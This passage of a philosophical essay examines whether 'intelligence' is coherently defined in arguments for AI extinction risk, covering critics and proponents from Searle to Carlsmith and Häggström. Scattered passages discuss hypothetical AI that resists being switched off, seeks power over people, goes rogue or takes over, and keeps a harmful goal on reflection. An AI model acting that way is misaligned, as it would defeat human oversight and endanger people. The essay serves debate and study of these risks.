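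The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the weakest. Searle denied that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, literally played chess, since it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight under Deep Blue's control. You would want to know which positions the computer tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and you wouldn't care whether it met the definition of a chess player. Bostrom had written that his idea of superintelligence left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, but Searle's review doesn't mention this.

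Software has already done expensive damage without having motives. In 2012, defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. Searle concedes that computers behave as if they had motives. That is enough for a proponent of the case for AI risk, because a system that behaves as if it wants to stay switched on will get in the way of people who try to switch it off.

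Searle could have made the stronger claim that a machine without consciousness could never plan or model other minds well enough to be dangerous. MIRI concedes that we can't rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness does for humans. But this is a claim about capability, so it needs some account of which tasks require consciousness and why. Deep Blue had shown that top-level chess doesn't. The claim would also reassure us only if machines could never be conscious, a premise many philosophers reject.

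### Learning human behaviour from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof, which is rare in this dispute. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce human-like AI by machine learning under idealised conditions. They claim to prove that even she would face an intractable problem, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of time would be enough.

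Ingenia's data consist of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a human did in it. She needs a method that takes such data and finds a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε.

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that would pass as human in situation s, and ε is a small margin. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them would pass, a guesser succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. This low requirement makes the result stronger, because if she can't find a program that beats guessing, she can't find one that acts like a person either.

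The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given a source of data and promised that either some short, fast program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. Computer scientists have shown that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions. Suppose Ingenia had a learning method that always worked. You could run it on the data, test the resulting program on fresh samples, and tell which case you had by whether the program beat guessing. Her method would solve a problem that no efficient method can solve, so she can't have one.

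Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem, with the qualification that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". In the abstract of another talk, published by the Society for Mathematical Psychology, she concludes from the theorem that any AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys" of human thought.

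The weak point is the phrase "always worked". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof needs a method that can learn from any source of data from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Ingenia only needs one that can learn from human behaviour, and such a method could exist even if the more general one doesn't. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves.

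Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Every step goes through as before, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which programs have done well since 2012. In case someone objects that engineers got lucky with an intractable problem, he gives an easier example, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which the same proof would also show to be intractable.

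The theorem is about the worst case. For every efficient learning method, some source of data defeats it, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a source. Parts of human behaviour may be unlearnable. People sometimes encrypt messages, and a machine couldn't predict the output of a perfect cipher without the secret key. But another human couldn't either, so this example doesn't test whether a machine can match us.

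Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is achievable, and he allows that we may never find learning methods suited to it. He thinks that repairing the proof by van Rooij and her colleagues would require a precise mathematical description of human-like behaviour. This gives Stephen's demand some support in this one case, because they claim to have proved something about learning that behaviour.

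Our own existence counts against extending the result to every way of making a human-level mind. Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is an intractable problem, then either evolution got exponentially lucky or P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think that P = NP is false. Evolution's billions of years don't remove the difficulty, because if the work doubles with each unit added to the size of a problem, a billion times as much time is enough for only about 30 more units (2³⁰ is about a billion). The easiest solution is to accept that this problem isn't as hard as the worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues could also fairly reply that evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour, so their theorem doesn't apply to it. But then the theorem also doesn't apply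 to engineers who use other methods, such as letting a system learn by trial and error, and a system doesn't have to act like a human to be dangerous.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their earlier book that AGI is impossible, and not merely distant or difficult. They come closer than most critics to giving Stephen what he asks for, since they say both what intelligence is and why computers can't have it. In their view, intelligence is the brain's ability to respond suitably, without preparation, to processes that don't follow a regular pattern. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

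1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model that captures the whole behaviour of such a system, whether by writing equations or by training a neural network.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. A machine would need a model of the whole system to have human-level intelligence.
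5. So no machine will ever have it.

They base the second premise on the idea that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so if a large crowd starts with £100 each, their average holding after ten rounds is about £163. But a gambler who wins five rounds and loses five has only £59, because a win and a loss together multiply his money by 0.9. A few lucky gamblers pull the average up, while almost everyone who keeps playing is ruined.

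Landgrebe and Smith say that a machine learning system trained on past data is only guaranteed to do well if new data come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing situations that differ from earlier ones, so a low error rate in training does not guarantee that the system will handle them well.

That is a real limit, but it doesn't show impossibility. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet one line of arithmetic describes it completely, and a program could learn its fixed odds by watching a few thousand rounds. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, so they need another reason to think that human life has too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from. A method without a guarantee may also still work, as human judgment usually does.

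They are more convincing against two common arguments on the other side. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They answer that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, or that there is a stable function to find. The second argument is that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. They agree that the brain is physical, but point out that a simulation would need the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and nobody can measure that state. This is a serious objection to the claim that the brain's physical nature proves we will build AGI.

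The best reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that building AGI doesn't require copying a brain. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university in Buffalo, makes this reply in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a response to their book. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing how it works inside, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort the same list of names using different steps. AGI would only have to perform within the range of human ability, and humans aren't perfect. Landgrebe and Smith had written that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers aren't that reliable either, and that we should ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

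He also pointed out that they move from "known" to "possible" mathematics. They say in their book that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, which doesn't show that no other type exists. In the new essay they extend the claim to mathematics that nobody has invented yet, but their only support is that they "do not think" the human mind can create it.

Landgrebe and Smith describe an audit by OpenAI of a popular programming test. It examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Seeing solutions beforehand raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this vindicates their thesis, and that models still achieve something on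 tests designed to prevent such leaks. They predict that machines won't cope with constantly renewed tests that use irregular data no model has seen. This prediction could be proved wrong within a few years, unlike their claim of impossibility.

### Hard problems

Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI laboratory and is now an investor, also looks for a mathematical limit, but one that would apply to anything that solves problems. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published on the site of his investment firm, Pebblebed, he complains that nobody can prove a theorem about "intelligence" because the word has no technical meaning, whereas "hard" does. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities or the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag of limited capacity, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and almost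 all experts believe that none exists.

Adams infers that such problems would box in a superintelligence, as they do us, however clever it was. He also suggests building boxes for AI on purpose, as cryptographers design ciphers that nobody can break without solving a hard problem. More intelligence doesn't make every calculation feasible, so he has a point against proponents who assume the machine could compute almost anything and go straight on to how it would seize the power grid.

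His argument works only if gaining power requires solving problems that are hard in practice, and he doesn't show this. He uses "hard" to describe a problem's worst cases. Finding the shortest tour through a set of points is hard in this sense, but in 2006 a team of mathematicians finished computing the shortest tour through 85,900 points taken from the design of a computer chip. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, and a route one per cent longer than the best is nearly always good enough. Worst-case hardness isn't enough for cryptography either, which needs problems that are hard in typical cases and for which a near miss is worthless. Even then, an intruder who can't break the cipher may be able to trick an employee into revealing the password.

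The limits also apply to humans. In 1950, some people argued from the theorems of Kurt Gödel and others that every machine must fail at some questions, and that human minds are therefore superior. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits. Adams avoids that mistake, since he says that humans face hard problems too. But we can't infer from shared limits which side would win. A grandmaster beats a beginner at chess even though neither can calculate the game to the end from the opening position.

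## The case that no account of human intelligence is needed

Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to explain human intelligence. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on their book's website, they write that their claims, right or wrong, don't depend on any special insight into how intelligence works inside. They compare themselves to people who can see a truck coming at them without a model of its internals. They define intelligence functionally, as whatever does a certain job, regardless of its mechanism. Other writers who share this position would rather drop the word "intelligence" and ask what a machine can do.

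### Engines

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on the site, begins with a physicist who has to say what an engine is. She might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, and to a rock as something that isn't one. If pressed for a definition, she might say that an engine turns some other form of energy into motion. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, so no list of parts would cover both.

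Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call anything that does the work of intelligence an intelligence. They divide that work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). The stock market predicts in a narrow field, since share prices forecast company news better than almost any individual can. The chess program Stockfish steers chess games to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. The two work differently from each other and from a brain.

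The definition would be circular if it stopped at "the work of intelligence", but it goes on to name work whose results we can check. We can tell whether a forecast came true, or whether Stockfish won, without first deciding whether either took intelligence. The definition isn't meant to stop other people from using the word differently, since "words are just words".

### Scoring predictions

They also claim that there is roughly one really good way to score predictions. For example, suppose you train an AI to forecast the colour of the sky by having it give each possible colour a number and rewarding it in proportion to the number it gave the right one. It soon learns to give every colour an enormous number, so you require the numbers to be probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

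This still doesn't make the AI honest. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky and the AI reports 80 per cent for blue and 20 per cent for not blue, its average reward is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If it claims to be certain of blue, it earns 1 on four days out of five and nothing on the fifth, for an average of 0.80. It does better by exaggerating. (The website gives 0.64 instead of 0.68, a slip that leaves out the reward for the days that aren't blue. The point survives.)

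The remedy is to score the AI by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the true chance of blue is p and the AI reports q, its average score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q equals p. These scores are never above zero, and the closer they are to zero, the better. When the true chance is 80 per cent, reporting 80 per cent earns about −0.50 on average and reporting 99 per cent earns about −0.93. Claiming certainty is ruinous, because the first grey day brings a score of minus infinity.

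Other rules reward honesty too, such as the squared error that many weather forecasters use. An added advantage of the logarithm is that the total score doesn't depend on how you divide up the questions. If the AI gives 80 per cent to a blue sky, and 90 per cent to dry ground when the sky is blue, it gives 72 per cent to "blue and dry". When the day turns out blue and dry, the scores for the two separate forecasts add up to the score for the combined one, because ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = ln 0.72.

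Anyone can use this rule to score a person, a market or a computer program without knowing how it works, so it answers the complaint that nobody could tell when there was more of this kind of ability. But a score depends on the set of questions. If one forecaster is better at predicting rain and another is better at predicting elections, the overall winner depends on how many questions of each kind the examiner asks, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right mixture.

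### Why the goal is left open

To score how well someone steers, you also have to know what outcome they want. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Alice, who likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, who has the opposite tastes. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice has made a mistake.

They support this point with a theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between gambles by someone whose preferences meet four conditions:

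- She can compare any two gambles, even if only to say that she likes them equally.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If B comes between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when the same chance of some third thing is mixed into both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can then give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. For example, we can set Alice's utility at 1 for pepperoni and 0 for pineapple. If she is indifferent between a plain pizza and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of pepperoni and a 40 per cent chance of pineapple, the plain pizza has a utility of 0.6.

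Someone who violates the conditions can waste resources. If Alice preferred pepperoni to plain, plain to pineapple and pineapple to pepperoni, she would pay a few pence for each swap and end up with the pizza she started with. But Bob can satisfy all four conditions as well as Alice does, because none of them restricts what he may want. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares call the goal a "free parameter", and the orthogonality thesis is based on the same idea.

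They describe the theorem as covering beliefs as well as goals, but von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both beliefs and goals from a person's choices. More seriously, the theorem doesn't show that any particular machine has goals. We could say that even the physicist's rock wants above all to lie where it is, and its behaviour would never contradict that description. The theorem also doesn't specify which goals an efficient goal-seeker would have, or give any reason to think that anyone will build one.

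### Adding up every task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter directly addressed the problem of the examiner's mixture. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they surveyed definitions by psychologists and other experts, condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula. Eden mentioned their definition as one that provides no usable measure.

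In their framework, an agent acts, and its environment sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses whether two tossed coins will show no heads, one head or two, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter define the agent's intelligence as

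Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule for producing observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
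- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights follow Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected answer for what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that try simple patterns first, so they give simple environments more weight.

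A toy version with two environments shows the effect. One takes 3 bits to describe and has a weight of 1/8, and the other takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. A specialist that earns 0.1 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores about 0.044. A generalist that earns 0.6 and 0.4 scores about 0.088, twice as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low rating to Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

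Nobody can calculate the real sum, because it has infinitely many terms and each of them requires K. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those would never stop, and Turing's 1936 proof means that no general method can tell you which. Legg and Hutter accept this because they distinguish a definition from a test. They point out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, which nobody can verify, and then test real sequences for particular patterns. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to make a practical test by running agents in a random sample of environments.

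The weights are a more troubling problem. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to judge intelligence by performance across many environments, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they find the word "simplicity" vague. Kolmogorov complexity makes it precise, but only after you choose a programming language. Changing the language shifts the complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a shift of just ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

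The extinction argument can still hold despite this problem because it doesn't need a complete ranking. If an agent did better than humans in every environment, which decision theorists call dominance, it would score higher under any weights. Yudkowsky and Soares assume something close to this when they define superintelligence as AI that no human or group of humans could compete with in "any practically important domain". This definition avoids the dispute over weights, but an AI that met it would be much harder to build.

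### Doing without the word

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoids most of these difficulties by hardly using the word. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating "intelligence", but adds that "very little will rest on the term" and invites anyone who objects to substitute the list. He explicitly doesn't mean a general power to achieve objectives, so he uses the word more narrowly than Legg and Hutter or Yudkowsky and Soares. His argument is about AI systems with three properties:

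- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained power over people, for example by preventing them from switching it off.

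A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the game. A thermostat keeps a room warm without planning anything. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner only if it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own. For Carlsmith, a system only has to come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans, whether or not it thinks as humans do.

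He admits that his standard for capability is imprecise, partly because the tasks that bring power change as technology does. He also thinks that muddled ideas about agency are among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. But this vagueness is easier to manage than vagueness about intelligence, because testers can find out whether a system can break into a well-defended computer network even if they disagree about whether it is intelligent.

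### Gold and fool's gold

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued that it does. They started from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they look for increasingly demanding evidence, from ordinary conversation through olympiad medals to revolutionary discoveries, and think the leading models have passed the first two levels.

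The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a post on his blog, replied that their definition breaks the rules of good definitions. It is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". It is also too broad, because it doesn't distinguish real intelligence from mimicry. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold and not pyrite. Finally, it describes the effects of intelligence rather than its essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but its chemical composition is what makes it water. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

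The charge of circularity would also apply to a definition of superintelligence in terms of "cognitive tasks". A proponent can avoid this by naming the tasks, as Carlsmith does. The charge about mimicry is correct, but it matters more to Chen and his co-authors, who want to establish that AI really is intelligent, than to the extinction argument. An AI that only mimicked intelligence could do the same harm if it had the same abilities, just as a lump of pyrite can break a window as well as a lump of gold.

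Feser compares AI to stage magic, which by the nature of its methods can only simulate the real thing. But a conjuror who pretends to saw an assistant in half leaves the assistant uncut, whereas a program that "merely simulates" finding a flaw in a bank's security has found the flaw. MIRI gave much the same answer to Searle when he denied that Deep Blue really played chess.

Feser's argument is about what machines are, and it leaves open what they could do to us unless mimicry must always fail at some task that matters. He could answer that it must, but he doesn't name such a task, and a reader who commented below his post asked whether there was one. He notes that missed nuances of meaning often expose AI programs as simulations, but he allows that more data or better algorithms might fix these failures and make the simulation more convincing.

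### Whether the definition assumes the conclusion

Reason's reviewer accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, and the claim that its goals will be a problem becomes a tautology. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict your journey time without being able to clear the traffic.

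If the argument were a tautology, it would give us no reason to worry. But the definition only determines what to call a machine that predicts without steering. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that such a machine does half of what intelligence does, but they would then need evidence that developers will also build machines that steer. Carlsmith's formulation makes this easier to see because he lists planning separately from capability. He thinks developers will have reasons to build planners, since planning is useful for many tasks and may emerge as a by-product of training for other things. He also gives reasons for doubt. For instance, translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, and a factory may do better with specialised systems.

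The reviewer thinks there is little to fear from today's agents, because language models only predict, and the parts that set goals and make plans are traditional, interpretable code written by programmers. This description of agents was already out of date when the book appeared. In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent it had trained by trial and error to search the web and work through problems in many steps, so its ability to plan a search came at least partly from training.

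Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that very good prediction requires some steering. A physicist who wants to predict the behaviour of matter has to design experiments, and to change her plans if she discovers halfway through that she needs stronger magnets. The reviewer replies that a weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts but still wouldn't control the weather. The reviewer is right, because a system that can run a laboratory may still be far from able to control the world. The need for experiments shows only that a pure predictor might be less accurate or harder to build than it sounds.

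The accusation has more force against Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence. If no human group can compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain, then one that turns against us wins almost by definition, and the fourth premise of the extinction argument needs little further support. But the first premise becomes harder to support, because it is now the claim that developers will probably build something no government or army could resist. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for this claim later in the book, and the argument depends on those reasons.

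The reviewer's best counterexample is the market. Prices reflect expected shortages and direct resources to where people value them most, so markets both predict and steer. Nobody fully understands or controls markets, yet they have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe. Prediction and steering therefore aren't enough to make something dangerous. Markets don't meet Carlsmith's criteria, because a stock exchange has no model of what would happen if the government closed it and makes no plans to prevent that. Its traders might lobby against closure, but they are people with human interests. The market is a good reason to prefer Carlsmith's three properties to the looser definition, but it doesn't count against a warning about machines that have all three.

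### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want to stop using the word "intelligence", but their aim is to criticise the warnings. Their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute replaces it with capability and power, and defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that AI systems must therefore gain power, because people can limit what the systems can access, monitor them and build circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong.

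The journalist Timothy Lee also thinks the step from ability to power is the weakest in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he points out that the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park helped win a world war without gaining much political power. Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge, though Lee considers them less intelligent than Enrico Fermi or Alan Turing.

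On the functional definition, it isn't clear that politicians like Roosevelt were less intelligent than physicists like Fermi. Winning elections and holding an alliance together are forms of steering, and Roosevelt was better at them than Fermi. The website warns readers against thinking of AI as "artificial book smarts" for this reason. But this reply brings back the tautology if "good at steering" simply means "gets what it wants", because a superintelligence would then get power by definition.

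To avoid this, we should judge skill at steering separately from money, weapons and allies, just as we judge an engine's power separately from the fuel in its tank. Lee makes this point about chess, where both players start with equal pieces and a small difference in skill can be decisive. An AI that went rogue would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. Those opponents could also ask other AI systems for advice, so the rogue AI would have to outwit humans advised by the second-best AI. A strong chess program can beat most amateurs when it starts a knight down, but it would lose if it started with only a king. We can't tell from the definition or the chess results which handicap is closer to a rogue AI's position.

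Lee and the reviewer in Reason also doubt that anyone, however clever, could predict societies, wars or living organisms well enough to control them. Lee finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Yet they guess that a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" in less than a week and then design new life forms.

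Dominitz and Manski study a kind of uncertainty that more computing power or more of the same data can't remove. They mention that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 per cent. If 2 per cent of voters answer a poll and 52 per cent of those support a candidate, her true support could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, because we know nothing about the other 98 per cent. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. To narrow it, a pollster needs a different kind of data or a believable assumption about the people who didn't answer. A superintelligence with only the poll would be in the same position, although it might be better at finding other data.

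These limits are real, but control doesn't always require detailed prediction. A driver can't predict the movements of every car on her way to work, but she usually gets there because she watches the road and corrects her course. An AI could steer a society it couldn't predict in the same way, but it would have to wait to see the effects of each action, which would give people time to notice. The objection is therefore strongest against stories in which the AI designs new organisms within a week and wins before anyone can respond, and weaker against a slow takeover by systems that people have already put in charge of important work.

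Narayanan and Kapoor make their view easier to test by predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They add that giving up a £20 bonus to charity, as in one persuasion experiment, is too small a sacrifice to settle the second prediction. We can check both predictions without a theory of intelligence, and proponents of the case for AI risk should be just as interested in the results.

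### What the definitions leave open

Defining intelligence as prediction and steering, or replacing it with Carlsmith's three properties, answers the charge that the warnings are meaningless. Critics can still question whether anyone will build the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe and, if so, what goals it will have. The comparison with an oncoming truck doesn't settle this, because people who see a truck coming already know it exists.

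Carlsmith dealt with this by giving each of his six premises a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI with the three properties | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
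| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. A critic could accept all his definitions, halve the third, fourth and fifth probabilities, and get about 0.6 per cent. A proponent using the same definitions could raise each of those three to 90 per cent and get about 36 per cent. They would still disagree about how hard it is to give a machine the right goals, how it would behave with the wrong ones, and whether people could stop it.

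## Whether "intelligence" changes meaning within the argument

A functional definition helps proponents only if they use it consistently. An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning partway through, and anyone can spot this without a theory of the mind. For example:

1. Sam left his canoe at the bank.
2. The bank is closed on Sundays.
3. So Sam can't get his canoe back on a Sunday.

Both premises can be true if the canoe is beside the river and the bank on the high street closes on Sundays, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If "bank" means the riverside both times, the second premise is false, because riversides don't close. If it means the financial institution both times, the first premise is false. The argument works only if a single meaning makes both premises true.

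### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the extinction argument of the same mistake. The two philosophers, who were then at Eindhoven University of Technology, reduce it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
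3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will* and illustrated with an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". They don't object that the word is undefined. In the first premise, a superintelligence has more of what they call general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. In the second, Bostrom means what they call instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to any given end.

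Anything with general intelligence also has instrumental intelligence, but that doesn't show that the second premise covers it. The rest of general intelligence might restrict a system's goals even if the instrumental part doesn't. Similarly, skill at driving is compatible with any destination, but a bus driver with that skill still has to follow a set route as part of her job.

Müller and Cannon try each meaning in both premises. They first take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to question that goal. An AI that greatly exceeded us in every domain should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that any goal could be combined with any level of intelligence.

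The argument could instead use "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but isn't dangerous, because it considers only the game. To make such a program dangerous, proponents imagine it working out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that dominating the world would improve its chances. The program would then be considering what matters outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may lose one to win the war. They ask why a program that can think like the general would never consider whether anything is more important than winning at Go, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

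Their example suggests where the line might be. The general gives up a battle to win the war, revising a smaller goal to serve a larger one that stays fixed. Her job doesn't require her to ask whether the war is worth winning.

Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI. As they acknowledge, their objection undercuts the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and they think the stakes justify investigating the risk in case they are wrong.

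Müller and Cannon also invited criticism on LessWrong, in the discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One commenter offered a version of AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a mathematically defined agent that would pursue whatever reward it was given, but running it would take more computation than our universe allows. It would be superintelligent, and its goal would never change. Another commenter replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, and Müller and Cannon agreed. But if AIXI could pursue a fixed reward in almost any environment without questioning it, a system can take into account far more than a game board without reflecting on its ultimate goal. The combination is therefore coherent, though this doesn't show that anyone could build such a system.

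### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, thinks the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, would have us read it like this:

1. AI that is far better than humans at achieving goals in a wide range of environments is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
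2. Any level of this ability can go with any goals.
3. So AI with a very high level of it poses an existential risk to humanity.

He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and he counts reflection and ethical reasoning among those aspects. This gives "intelligence" one meaning throughout the argument, but he still has to show that a system able to reflect on its goals could keep a terrible one.

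Müller and Cannon listed four things a defender might say about such a system: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but wouldn't, it would reflect on them but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence could do any kind of thinking that humans can. He rejects the last because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He doesn't know how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, meaning those it pursues for their own sake, but his case depends on what would happen when it did.

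Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping the old goal will nearly always lead to more, so the AI keeps it.

Häggström allows exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, it promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips than refusing.

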